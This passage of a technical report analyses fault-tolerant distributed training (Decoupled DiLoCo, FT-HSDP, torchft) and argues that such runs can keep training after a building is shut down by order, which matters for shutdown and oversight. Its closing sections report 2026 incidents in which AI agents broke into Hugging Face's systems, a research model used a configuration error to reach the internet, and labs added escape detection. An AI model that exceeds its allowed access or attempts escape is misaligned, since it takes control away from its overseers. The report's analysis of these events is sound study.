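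Losing a learner can therefore delay training more than losing a machine in a synchronous run. If steps take 20 seconds, as in Meta's test, and a round has 100 steps, each round lasts 33 minutes. A learner that fails halfway through and takes ten minutes to repair has to restart the round and repeat 17 minutes of work. The other learners finish on schedule and then idle for 27 minutes. Saving the learner's own state more often would shorten the wait, as would dropping the missing learner from the average, as torchft does.

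Speed differences cause smaller stalls all the time. In a Google test with eight learners on two generations of TPU, the slowest learner was 18% slower than the fastest, and the engineers added another 10% of random variation. When the learners had to wait for all eight at every exchange, goodput fell to 84%.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), which Google published in April 2026, describes a version of DiLoCo in which no learner waits for another. The design is based on a principle from distributed databases that a system on an unreliable network cannot always be both consistent and available. Synchronous training prioritizes consistency, while Decoupled DiLoCo lets the learners' parameters differ for a while so that training can continue.

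The learners don't average their changes among themselves. They communicate with a synchronizer, a program that keeps the official copy of the model and the outer optimizer's records. It runs on ordinary processors, because it does only simple arithmetic on the parameters. In Google's experiments the model had 24 fragments, and each came up for merging once every 24 steps. For each fragment, the system goes through these stages:

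1. After every step, each learner reports its progress to the synchronizer, including how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received that fragment.
2. When the fragment's turn comes, the synchronizer waits until at least K learners have reported. K is the quorum.
3. It then waits a little longer for late learners. This extra time is the grace window.
4. It copies the fragment from every learner that has reported, merges the copies and applies the outer optimizer.
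5. It sends the new fragment to all connected learners. Each one overwrites its own version and carries on training.

The learners do all this in the background, between their own training steps. A learner that has stopped does not report, so the synchronizer leaves it out.

### The quorum and the grace window

In most of Google's experiments K was 1, so a merge needed only one working learner. A quorum that low causes a problem when learners run at different speeds. As soon as the first learner reports, the synchronizer merges that learner's fragment and moves on, so the learners hardly combine their work.

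The grace window fixes this without making any learner wait. A fragment has to return within τ training steps, and Google set τ to 2. The time left over is

slack = τ × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to merge and send)

The grace window can use up to a fixed share of this slack. With 20-second steps, two steps last 40 seconds. If reaching a quorum takes 6 seconds and the merge takes 14, the slack is 20 seconds, and a share of 80% gives late learners up to another 16 seconds to report.

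The test with two TPU generations shows how much the window matters. It used a model with two billion parameters, and the scores are averages over sets of text and vision benchmarks.

| Quorum | Grace window | Goodput | Text score | Vision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 learners | None | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| 1 learner | None | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| 1 learner | Yes | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

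*Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) describes a coordinator that times merges in clusters that also serve users. It scores each possible moment, adding points for training progress and subtracting them for network load, user traffic, checkpoint writing and out-of-date learners.

### The merging formula

The learners have done different amounts of work by the time the synchronizer merges a fragment, so it gives each learner m a weight:

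w_m = tokens_m × (tokens_m / steps_m)

The first factor rewards the amount of data and the second rewards large batches. The merged change is the weighted average over the learners that reported,

Δ = Σ w_m × (Θ − θ_m) / Σ w_m

where Θ is the official fragment after its last merge and θ_m is learner m's version. The outer optimizer then turns Θ and Δ into the new fragment, as in ordinary DiLoCo. An absent learner has a weight of zero.

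Suppose learner A has processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps. Learner B is slow and has processed 12 million in 12 steps. Learner C has lost half its chips and has processed 12 million in 24 steps. Their weights are 24, 12 and 6, so A contributes 57% of the average, B 29% and C 14%. C has half B's weight because its batches were half as large, although both processed the same number of tokens.

A plain weighted average has a drawback when the number of learners changes. Douillard and colleagues found that the learners' changes point in almost perpendicular directions. The average of M such changes is only about 1/√M as long as each one, or 35% with eight learners and 25% with 16. The outer optimizer's settings would then need adjusting for each number of learners. Google's solution, radial-directional averaging, averages the lengths and the directions separately and multiplies the results:

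Δ = (average of ‖Δ_m‖) × (average of Δ_m / ‖Δ_m‖, rescaled to length 1)

Here Δ_m = Θ − θ_m is learner m's change, ‖Δ_m‖ is its length, and both averages use the weights w_m. With 16 learners, this method raised the text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the vision score from 28.2 to 33.6. Google uses the plain average only for the embedding, the part of the model that converts tokens into numbers, because the learners' changes to it are often not perpendicular.

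### How a lost learner returns

After a short interruption, a learner resumes with its old parameters. The synchronizer then sends it new fragments one at a time, replacing the learner's whole model within 24 merges.

A learner that has been away for longer, or is joining for the first time, needs a fresh copy of the parameters and optimizer records. It connects to the synchronizer, waits for the next fragment and notes its step number, then asks a healthy learner for the copy. The healthy learner trains normally until it has received the same fragment, then sends the copy. Meanwhile, the requesting learner stores every new fragment that arrives and applies them all when the copy is complete, which guarantees that it misses no update.

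The copy is three times the size of the model because it includes the optimizer's state, which is twice as large as the parameters. For a model with 12 billion parameters at 16 bits each, that is 576 gigabits, which takes almost two minutes to send over a 5 Gbps link. The other learners keep training during the transfer unless it lasts longer than 24 merges. An elastic data-parallel run has to stop until the transfer is finished.

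### If the synchronizer fails

Douillard and colleagues report no test in which the synchronizer failed. They rely on its hardware being more dependable because it uses few machines and no accelerators. They also divide it into one shard per learner. If a learner disappears, its shard keeps running and takes part in the merge with a weight of zero.

Judging by the design, the learners would go on training without the synchronizer, each on its own model, because they never wait for it. The models would drift apart, as in a DiLoCo round that never ended. No lost learner could return, because returning starts with a fragment from the synchronizer. The run could not finish either, because the learners get the global step count from the synchronizer.

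The remedy is a checkpoint. At regular intervals, the synchronizer saves the official model and sends out a marker, and each learner saves its own state when the marker arrives. The synchronizer also records messages in transit so that the saved states are consistent with each other. The checkpoint leaves out learners that were down at the time, and they recover from a healthy learner after the restart.

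Losing one shard would probably also stop the merging, because the shards combine their data with an all-reduce. In Google's bandwidth calculations, data centres exchange fragments in a ring, which suggests that each one has a shard. If so, losing a whole site could stop the merging. The failure tests removed only learners, so they do not cover a power cut that takes out a learner and its shard together.

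### What Google simulated and what it ran

Google's announcement, Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, gives four main results. Two come from simulations.

| Result | Data-parallel training | Decoupled DiLoCo | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth for eight data centres | 198 Gbps | 0.84 Gbps | Simulation, five-billion-parameter model |
| Goodput with frequent failures | 27% | 88% | Simulation, 1.2 million chips |
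| Average benchmark score | 64.4% | 64.1% | Real training |
| Speed across four US regions | 1 | More than 20 | Real training, 12-billion-parameter model |

The bandwidth figures are what each method needs to keep the chips computing 95% of the time with one-second steps. Google compressed the data for Decoupled DiLoCo from 16 bits per number to 4, but the data-parallel figure is for uncompressed data. Without compression, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 Gbps, and the saving is 60-fold instead of 236-fold. Four bits seem safe, since the loss rose by only 0.09% in a test with a small model, but with two bits it rose by 32%.

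The 27% goodput is for data-parallel training with no elasticity. The fairer comparison is the elastic method that Google already used for Gemini 2.5, which reaches 58% in the simulation.

| Simulated chips | Time between failures | Data-parallel, no elasticity | Data-parallel, elastic | Decoupled, 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3.5 min | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 300,000 | 1.8 min | 57% | 80% | 96% |
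| 1.2 million | 26 s | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 13 s | 18% | 40% | 80% |

The simulation assumes that each chip fails once a year on average. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had the equivalent of one interruption per GPU every nine and a half years. At that rate, a cluster would need about 1.4 million GPUs to fail as often as the simulated 150,000-chip cluster, where the elastic method still reaches 88%. Google did not compare its system with FT-HSDP.

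Douillard and colleagues point out that a run with M learners has about the same goodput as a single synchronous run with 1/M as many chips. In the table, eight learners with 1.2 million chips in total reach 88%, as does one elastic run with 150,000. When a chip fails, only its learner has to reorganize, so the run behaves like eight smaller, more reliable runs.

Google trained the models behind the benchmark result but simulated the failures. A program generated a list of failures for 1.2 million simulated chips, and the real run, on about a thousand chips, removed learners or reduced their batches according to the list. The model had five billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. The difference of 0.3 points between the two methods is within the noise, because the data-parallel model scored about 0.1 points higher with simulated failures than without.

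After further training to follow instructions, results on individual tests varied more. Decoupled DiLoCo with failures scored 18.3 on a general knowledge test, compared with 21.4 for data-parallel training, but 28.7 on school mathematics, compared with 23.8. In pre-training, 16 learners did slightly worse than eight, especially on vision tasks. Douillard and colleagues expect a larger model and more training data to close that gap.

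The 12-billion-parameter run used eight learners, with three in the western United States, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. The links between them carried 2 to 5 Gbps. Training was about as fast as with all eight learners in one data centre, because each exchange fitted within a single training step. The data-parallel run over the same links was at least 10 to 20 times slower. Douillard and colleagues call this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a developer planning such a run would reserve more bandwidth. They report speeds for this model but no benchmark scores.

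Google also tested learners that come and go on a schedule. A run with four permanent learners received up to 12 more at intervals, as if spare chips became available every night. With all 12, training took 62% of the original time and produced an equally good model. That run repeatedly dropped from 16 learners to four without harming the model, although the system planned those departures.

### Averaging without a full stop

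Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues at the start-up Pluralis Research reduce the waiting without a central synchronizer. They target single GPUs on consumer internet connections, which are slow and fail often. They split the exchange at the end of a DiLoCo round into two parts.

The first part averages the learners' parameters from the end of the previous round. It runs in the background while the learners train, so it adds no delay if it finishes before the round ends. The second part mixes the newest changes. The learners have to wait for this part, but each exchanges data with only one randomly chosen partner, a method known as gossip. One exchange among eight learners removes a little more than half of the difference between them, measured as squared distance from the average.

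An operator can leave out the second part, apply it to all the parameters, or apply it only to the most sensitive ones. The table shows the trade-off for eight learners with H = 100 on 200-megabit links. The perplexities come from real training and the computing times from a simulator.

| Method | Perplexity | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training | 17.53 | 1% |
| DiLoCo | 18.65 | 53% |
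| Background average and gossip | 18.80 | 66% |
| Background average, gossip for 43% of parameters | 19.15 | 82% |
| Background average only | 19.42 | 100% |

At these speeds, processing a trillion tokens would take about 16 weeks with the background average alone and 29 weeks with DiLoCo. In a simulation where 5% of communications failed, DiLoCo slowed down at every bandwidth because it had to restart each failed exchange. The new method slowed down only when the repeated exchanges no longer fit in the background. A version that used only gossip never had to repeat an exchange, but its perplexity was 19.37, and with 16 learners it did much worse than DiLoCo (22.24 against 19.99).

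These tests cover brief link failures, in which the missing learner returns for the next exchange. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues write that full fault tolerance remains a challenge, especially when several learners are delayed together. A power cut at a site with many learners would cause this kind of delay.

### One developer's model across distant sites

Microsoft has made the most direct public claim of training at very large scale over long distances. It has linked data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". TechInformed lists OpenAI among the network's users.

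The phrase "one job" may cover more than a single training run. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated long-distance network that lets the company spread many kinds of work across the sites, including pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data production. Several linked jobs on different sites would also fit this description.

*PowerScale* (2026), a study of training across sites with limited power, says that Microsoft divides the model between sites, which requires a fast connection at all times. If so, Microsoft does not depend on infrequent synchronization, and each site holds parameters that the other lacks. Losing either site would then stop training until the operator reloads the missing part elsewhere, whereas each site in a DiLoCo run has the whole model.

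Other developers link buildings that are closer together. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* reports that Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, joins several buildings and is due to grow to about a million GPUs. Meta has already trained models on the cluster's first stage. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google's Virgo network treats a whole campus as one system and that Cisco and Marvell are building equipment for longer distances.

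A developer with its own fibre may not need DiLoCo to save bandwidth. The bandwidth needs Google simulated grow in proportion to model size and inversely with step length. For a trillion-parameter model with 20-second steps, they imply about 2,000 Gbps for data-parallel training over eight sites and 8.4 Gbps for Decoupled DiLoCo with compression. A dedicated fibre network can carry the larger amount, so this developer's stronger reason to use Decoupled DiLoCo would be that a failure at one site does not stop the others. Douillard calls the system practical for production-level training, but the largest model in Google's published tests of it has 12 billion parameters.

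## How far a run can shrink before it stops or becomes too slow

Meta's replicas and Google's decoupled learners can lose part of their hardware and keep training. How much they can lose depends on the minimum size the operator sets, whether the surviving chips have enough memory for the model, and how long the operator will wait for the result. As the largest runs shrink, they become too slow long before they run out of memory.

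### The minimum is a setting

In most of these systems, the operator sets the smallest permitted size, called the quorum. AMD's guide lists it as one value in a configuration file. With 12 replicas, an operator who requires a majority to prevent a split brain would set the quorum to seven. Training would then stop if six replicas disappeared, even though the other six could hold the model and work at half speed. To continue, the operator would have to lower the quorum and relaunch the job.

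Regrouping the surviving machines doesn't impose a lower limit either. Lee and colleagues write that NCCL and PyTorch now support shrinking a communication group to its surviving members. They cite a 2015 experiment in which shrinking a group took tens of milliseconds on hundreds of nodes.

### The memory floor

Memory sets a physical limit on how far a run can shrink. Training with Adam in standard mixed precision takes about 16 bytes of GPU memory per parameter.

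| Stored item | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| Working copy of the parameter | 2 |
| Its gradient | 2 |
| High-precision copy that the optimizer updates | 4 |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 |

A model with three trillion parameters therefore needs 3 trillion × 16 bytes, or 48 terabytes (TB), of memory. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes (GB), so 600 GPUs could hold it. That is 75 servers, or 0.6% of the 98,304 GPUs in Meta's full-scale test.

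This calculation assumes that the software divides everything evenly and fills each GPU. It also leaves out communication buffers and activations, the intermediate results that a GPU keeps from the forward pass for the backward pass. If those took up half of the memory, the run would need 1,200 GPUs. The minimum can also be lower, because servers can keep the optimizer's records in main memory. Moving all 12 bytes of records per parameter there would leave 12 TB on the GPUs, which fits on 150 of them. Each GPU would then have to fetch 240 GB of records at every step, which would take about 14 seconds at the speed Meta measured.

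Meta's experience suggests that the practical minimum is well above 600 GPUs. Spread over the 8,192 GPUs of one replica, 48 TB is less than 6 GB per GPU, yet Salpekar and colleagues had to move some of the records off the GPUs to relieve "memory pressure". Activations and buffers presumably filled much of the rest of the memory.

Few designs can get close to the floor anyway. FT-HSDP and torchft drop whole replicas and never redivide the survivors, so they need at least one intact replica, which in Meta's case means 8,192 GPUs. Elastic systems can redivide the model. *Tenplex* (2023) tested this with very large losses, training a model with 2.7 billion parameters on 16 GPUs, as two copies of eight GPUs each, and emulating the loss of 4, 8 and 12 GPUs. With 4 or 8 gone, a complete copy survived, and Tenplex rebuilt the job from it without repeating any steps. After the loss of 8, recovery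 took only 5% as long as in a system that always returned to the last checkpoint and repeated 50 steps on average. With 12 gone, no complete copy remained, so Tenplex also had to load the checkpoint and was only slightly faster than the other system.

### Twelve replicas in four buildings

A run squeezed from 98,304 GPUs onto 600 would need 164 times as long, so 60 remaining days of training would become 27 years. Speed usually sets the real limit, and the arithmetic is simple:

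days to finish = days left at full size × replicas at full size / replicas remaining

Take a run like Meta's, with 12 replicas spread evenly over four buildings and 60 days of training left.

| Buildings closed | Replicas left | Days to finish | Share of the remaining data processed by day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 60 | 100% |
| One | 9 | 80 | 75% |
| Two | 6 | 120 | 50% |
| Three | 3 | 240 | 25% |
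| Three, and two replicas in the fourth | 1 | 720 | 8% |

The table assumes that each GPU works as fast as before, as Meta measured with 11 replicas, and that the operator still wants to train on the same amount of data. It ignores the few minutes of stalling when a building drops out and the small gain from a smaller run having fewer failures. With nine replicas, Meta's pessimistic figure of 18 minutes between failures would become 24, and the run would finish in about 76 days instead of 80. At the lower failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, it would take about 79 days.

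A run reduced to its last replica has no other copy to recover from, so any failure would stop it and send it back to a stored checkpoint. At the pessimistic failure rate, this would happen about every 3.6 hours.

The 80 days also depend on what happens to the missing replicas' training data. FT-HSDP keeps that data for them, so if the building never reopened, the other nine replicas would finish their own shares on day 60 with a quarter of the remaining data still unread. The operator would then have to divide the unread data among the nine, or accept a model trained on less data and finish on time. Salpekar and colleagues mention reshuffling the data after a failure as a possible extension.

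A temporary closure delays the run much less. If the building reopens after ten days, the run has lost a quarter of that time, or two and a half days of work. A run that can't continue without the building loses all ten days.

Google's experiments with extra learners support the assumption that speed is proportional to size. Under that assumption, a run that did half of its computation with 4 learners and half with 16 should need 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 62.5% of the time that 4 learners would need alone. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports 62%. Ordinary data-parallel training in the same pattern took 80%. With only one or two extra learners, data-parallel training took 7% to 9% longer than with none, because new learners had to receive the model and exchange gradients over slow links. Synchronous runs over long distances may therefore do worse than the table shows.

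A run can keep going and still lose a lot of work. In Google's simulation with four learners and 2.4 million chips, uptime, the share of time when at least one learner is training, was 99%, but goodput was 73%.

Sites can also slow down without closing. OpenAI, for example, has promised that the US campuses it develops will use less electricity when emergencies strain the grid (Geman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*). Suppose the chips in one of the four buildings drop to 70% of their normal speed. A synchronous run with equal shares of data would then run at 70% of its normal speed, or at 75% without that building. Decoupled learners would keep about 92%.

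Nobody has defined when a run becomes too slow, and the answer depends on the operator's deadlines and costs. A 720-day run would still be going when newer GPUs overtook its hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* lists new generations of Nvidia GPUs for 2026, 2027 and 2028, and reports that the 2026 generation can train a mixture-of-experts model with a quarter as many GPUs.

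### Which designs continue without help

Suppose again that one building in four goes dark, and that it housed no service the rest of the run needs.

A run that relies on restarts stops when it loses a machine. In ByteDance's *MegaScale* (2024), a central driver process receives heartbeats from every machine. When a heartbeat is missing, the driver suspends the job everywhere, runs diagnostic tests on the machines, and later resumes from the latest checkpoint. Schedulers can relaunch a failed job automatically, but the new job normally requests as many machines as the old one. If a quarter of them are gone, the job waits until someone finds more machines or sets up a smaller layout.

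Elastic systems such as Chameleon and ElasWave choose the smaller layout automatically, so in principle nobody has to step in, even if the system must first load a checkpoint. Chameleon prepares plans only for the loss of a few nodes, so it would probably have to calculate a new plan after losing thousands.

After losing a site, runs that use FT-HSDP or torchft stall briefly and then continue on their own, as long as no replica spans two buildings. Runs that use Decoupled DiLoCo continue without stalling. In the original DiLoCo, the learners at the other sites finish their round and then wait, so an engineer has to restart the run without the missing learner. A run that splits a single copy of the model between sites, as Microsoft reportedly does, always needs a restart.

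### What the survivors still depend on

The remaining buildings need more than chips. The most urgent dependency is the coordinator, which takes a different form in each design.

| Design | Single point of failure during training | Usually replicated? |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from a checkpoint (*MegaScale*) | Driver process, and every machine in the run | Spares replace machines; the published design has one driver |
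| Live replacement (PHOENIX) | Coordinator process | No; its developers leave this to future work |
| Elastic slices (Gemini 2.5) | The program that controls all the chips | Google has published no details |
| FT-HSDP | Consensus service | Probably, since Meta compares it to Chubby and Delos, which keep several copies |
| torchft | Lighthouse | Usually not; PyTorch advises automatic restarts |
| DiLoCo | Every learner | No |
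| Decoupled DiLoCo | Synchronizer | Divided into shards, with its state saved in checkpoints |

Replication protects against the loss of a building only if the copies are in different buildings. A consensus service with three copies in three buildings survives the loss of any one building, because the two remaining copies still form a majority.

The job scheduler isn't involved in individual training steps, so the survivors can train without it for a while. They need it to replace broken machines. If the scheduler vanished with the closed building, each of the nine remaining replicas would drop out at its next hardware failure. At Meta's pessimistic rate, a replica fails every 3.6 hours on average, and the expected time until the last one stops is

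3.6 hours × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/9) ≈ 10 hours

At the lower failure rate, it would be about 28 hours. Some replicas would last longer, because a restart on the same machines fixes some failures. Slurm and Kubernetes, two widely used schedulers, can run with backup controllers, but operators have to set these up.

Losing the shared storage that holds the checkpoints doesn't immediately endanger the model, because any surviving replica has the current state in memory, but it removes the only fallback if all the replicas fail. In AMD's guide, every process must read the same checkpoint directory after a relaunch, so a checkpoint that exists only in a closed building can't be used until the building reopens. Storage systems normally keep redundant copies to protect against disk failures, but often within one site. Meta also writes each replica's position in the training data to storage at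 every step, so a storage outage could disrupt its run even while replicas survive.

Text data is small enough to keep at every site. Ten trillion tokens at four bytes each take 40 TB, less than the training state of the three-trillion-parameter model. Images and video need far more space. If the only copy of a dataset is in the closed building, the other replicas have no new batches beyond those they loaded in advance.

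The layout of the network determines whether the remaining sites can still reach each other. Meta links every building directly to every other, so three buildings stay connected when the fourth goes offline. If all traffic passed through one building, closing it would cut the others off from each other.

The run can continue for minutes without staff, but not for days. Software can handle most interruptions, but engineers have to investigate numerical errors and technicians have to replace broken parts. Operators can usually spread software work over several teams, but repairs require people at each site.

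### Losing a building and losing scattered machines

Designs based on replicas cope better with the loss of a building than with the same number of failures in random places. A building with 3,072 servers takes three of the 12 replicas with it. If 12 random servers failed at the same time, the expected number of damaged replicas would be

12 × (1 − (11/12)¹²) ≈ 8

In practice the software repairs scattered failures within minutes, so they seldom overlap that much.

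The pool of spare machines is too small to replace a building, and if the spares are spread evenly, a quarter of them are lost too. Backups in the memory of neighbouring machines may also be lost, because designers mostly planned for failed machines and network switches, not for the loss of a power supply or cooling plant that a whole building shares.

Synchronous training can itself strain that shared equipment. In *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*, Malik describes how GPUs that compute and pause in unison make a site's power use jump and fall within seconds. These swings wear out batteries, generators and cooling systems early. One of Malik's sources said gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had developed cracks. The sudden loss of one building would probably trigger the power smoother in the other three, as the failure of a single replica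 did in Meta's test.

Faults in site equipment seem to be getting more common, according to DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*, which draws on the Energy Incident Register. Part of the increase may only reflect the growing number of data centres.

The closest documented case is an outage at the campus in Abilene, Texas, that Crusoe and Oracle run for OpenAI. Early in 2026, winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling and forced several buildings offline for days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled*. By March, two of the planned eight buildings were running training and inference, the everyday use of finished models. It is unclear how many of the affected buildings were in use, and neither of the two Tom's Hardware articles used here mentions what happened to any training run. No operator appears to have published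 an account of what happened to a frontier run after it lost a whole building.

### The designs compared

None of the published tests removed a building, so the largest losses they measured are only a rough guide.

| Design | Unit of loss | Largest loss tested | Real or simulated | What halts the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot spares (ByteDance) | Machine | 32 machines behind one switch | Staged failure on real machines | Any failure, until replacements are ready |
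| Elastic rescheduling (*Tenplex*) | Any group of GPUs | 8 of 16 GPUs from memory, 12 of 16 with a checkpoint | Emulated faults on real GPUs | Too little memory, or no complete state |
| Elastic rescheduling (ElasWave) | Server | 3 of 12 servers | Real | Loss of a slice and its backup |
| Elastic slices (Gemini 2.5) | Slice of TPUs | One slice, about 3% of throughput | Real production run | Failed reconfiguration, or loss of the controlling program |
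| FT-HSDP | Replica | 1 of 12 replicas (8,192 GPUs) | Real | No replica left, or loss of the consensus service |
| torchft | Replica | 29 of 30 replicas (290 GPUs) | Deliberate failures on real GPUs | Fewer replicas than the minimum, or loss of the lighthouse |
| SPARe | Replica | More than 250 of 600 replicas | Simulated | Every holder of one data shard fails |
| DiLoCo | Learner | None | None | Any missing learner at the next exchange |
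| Decoupled DiLoCo | Learner | 12 of 16 learners | Real training, planned departures | Fewer learners than the quorum, or loss of the synchronizer |

The torchft test removed the largest share of a run, but that run had only 30 servers. Meta's test removed by far the most hardware, though only a third of the run's hardware in one building. Google's experiment shows that the model tolerates a much smaller run, but it doesn't show that the system survives a sudden loss of the same size.

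## Why the software treats an ordered partial shutdown like a hardware failure

Losing a building to a government order has the same effect on a training run as losing it to a power fault, because the software responds to missing machines and takes no account of the cause. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The software works out which machines belong to a run from signs of activity, such as heartbeats. When the heartbeats stop, nothing shows why.
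2. The remaining machines hold a complete copy of the training state.
3. The decision to continue is automatic as long as enough machines remain.
4. An order stops some of the run's machines, and nobody intervenes to stop the others.

The other machines therefore keep training. The published designs support the premises about heartbeats, training state and automatic continuation, with some exceptions. Whether anyone intervenes depends on the operator and the scope of the order.

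### A missed heartbeat gives no reason

FT-HSDP, the system Meta tested on 98,000 GPUs, drops a replica after a 60-second timer expires. Salpekar and colleagues explain that its gradient exchange also sorts errors into two categories. Timeouts and network errors from a partner GPU that has failed are recoverable, so the healthy GPU keeps running while FT-HSDP removes the partner and tries again. A faulty network card in the GPU's own server is fatal, and the program on that GPU shuts down. If someone switches a server off on an official's instructions, its partners get the same timeouts and network errors as they would if its power supply had burnt out.

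A better fault detector would not change this. The tracing tool that Meta plans to connect to FT-HSDP can show that a GPU never joined an exchange, or that it joined but made no progress, which usually identifies the server at fault. It does not show who or what stopped that server.

Meta's records already count deliberate stops as failures, since its list of interruptions includes host maintenance.

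Some systems do receive notice of a deliberate withdrawal. In ElasWave, a program called an agent runs beside each worker, checking the hardware and listening for messages from the cluster's scheduler. According to Kang and colleagues, the agents report failures, slow machines and scheduler withdrawals to the same planning component. ElasWave therefore handles preemption, in which an outside party takes machines for its own purposes, as an ordinary event. None of the three kinds of event can represent an order to end training. If the scheduler withdrew some of the machines to carry out such an order, ElasWave would shrink the job and continue.

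### The remaining machines hold the whole model

The survivors of an FT-HSDP run need nothing from the missing replica, because each already has the full training state in memory.

PyTorch's torchft test on Crusoe's servers used no checkpoints, so shutting down the cluster's storage would not have made the run lose its model.

The exceptions are runs that split a single copy of the model between sites, and elastic runs that lose both a slice of the optimizer's records and the backup of that slice. These runs need a checkpoint to continue.

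### Nobody has to approve the next step

FT-HSDP, torchft and Google's elastic slices all continue training after a failure without waiting for a person. People decide beforehand how much loss a run can continue through, by setting the minimum number of replicas. The Crusoe test had a minimum of one, so the software would have kept training after losing 29 of the 30 servers.

If an operator set the minimum at 30 out of 30, any partial shutdown would stop the whole run. Any broken server would stop it too, which would defeat the purpose of fault tolerance. The operator cannot set one minimum for breakdowns and another for ordered shutdowns, because a missed heartbeat looks the same in both cases.

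The Crusoe test is also the closest thing to a published trial of a partial shutdown. The engineers removed replicas with the cancel command in Slurm, the cluster's scheduler. An administrator could use the same command to carry out an order to shut down one server. PyTorch acknowledges that a real failure would normally start with an error inside the training program, whereas these stops came from outside, but the software still handled them as crashes. Each stop removed only one small server, so the test supports the general argument more than it supports applying that argument to a whole site.

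### A stopped replica can restart by itself

Fault-tolerant systems also try to return to full size, so they can undo a partial shutdown. In the Crusoe test, a script relaunched missing replicas to reach a target of 30. Cancelled and crashed jobs both counted as finished, so the script relaunched both.

In the first run, with one cancellation every 60 seconds and 0.4 replicas missing on average, each cancelled replica was absent for about

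0.4 × 60 seconds = 24 seconds

An administrator who cancelled one of these replicas and checked a minute later would probably have found it training again.

A larger replica takes longer to return, but the process is similar. If an order has closed a whole building, there may be no replacement machines, and the relaunched job has to wait in the scheduler's queue. It can start as soon as suitable machines become available. For example, if technicians restored power for an inspection, the replicas in that building could resume training before anyone had decided that they should.

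A lasting stop therefore has to include the relaunch software. In the Crusoe setup, someone would have to cancel the jobs and either lower the target from 30 or switch off the script. Even if an administrator had cancelled all 30 replicas, the script, if left running, would have launched 30 new ones within seconds. Because this run kept no checkpoints, the new replicas would have started from random parameters. A run with ordinary checkpoints could have resumed from the last one.

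### Who acts on the order

If the operator obeys an order to stop the run and shuts down the replicas, the coordinator and the relaunch software everywhere, training ends, and fault tolerance makes no difference. A fault-tolerant run may have more parts to cancel, but the list is still short for an operator who wants to comply. The Crusoe run consisted of 30 jobs, a coordinator and a script, whereas a synchronous run can be a single job.

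The result is different if the order applies to only one site, host or jurisdiction. Suppose it binds a cloud company that owns one of the four buildings in a run like Meta's test, and the company fully complies by switching off its servers. A synchronous run would stop in all four buildings until someone reorganised the job. With FT-HSDP, the nine replicas in the other three buildings continue after a few minutes. The developer may not have disobeyed the order, because it did not cover those buildings. Somebody would have to act to stop the rest of the run, and it may not be clear who is responsible for doing so.

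In the remaining case, the operator cannot or will not act. Its staff might have lost access to their control systems, or the company might have collapsed. An authority would then have to stop the machines itself. Closing one building would halt a synchronous run, and nobody would restart it on the remaining machines. A fault-tolerant run would continue in the other buildings until the authority closed those as well or disabled something they all depended on.

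Fault tolerance matters less if the operator can carry out the order but refuses. Its engineers could eventually restart a synchronous run on the machines that the authority had not reached. A fault-tolerant design would spare them the interruption and the work of reorganising the job, which might save minutes or days.

### The developer's single control point

A serious weakness of the argument is that a single developer normally launches the whole run and controls it from one place. In the Crusoe test, the coordinator and the relaunch script both ran on the cluster's head node, so an engineer with access to that machine could have stopped everything. FT-HSDP depends on one consensus service. A government would normally direct its order at the company, whose engineers can stop a fault-tolerant run about as easily as any other.

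The pauses of 2026 support this objection. The largest affected reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the model's parameters to earn higher scores. In July, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company immediately paused some uses of its most capable models on its research clusters, where the models could run code or use tools with internet access. Staff then checked each workload separately before letting it resume.

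OpenAI also stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements, but kept holding back some smaller experimental runs.

A second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that OpenAI improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes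 new offline training environments, which the company tested by having its strongest models try to break out.

Anthropic stopped part of its training in a similar way. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports a pause of several weeks in higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts its tasks. Most RL training had resumed by that date, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review, and others for an updated program to detect attempts to escape.

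The most recent pause concerns pre-training, the earlier and usually longer stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would not start pre-training its next model until at least January. According to the announcement, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the delay will last six weeks or more and no security incident caused it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January.

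### What the pauses did not test

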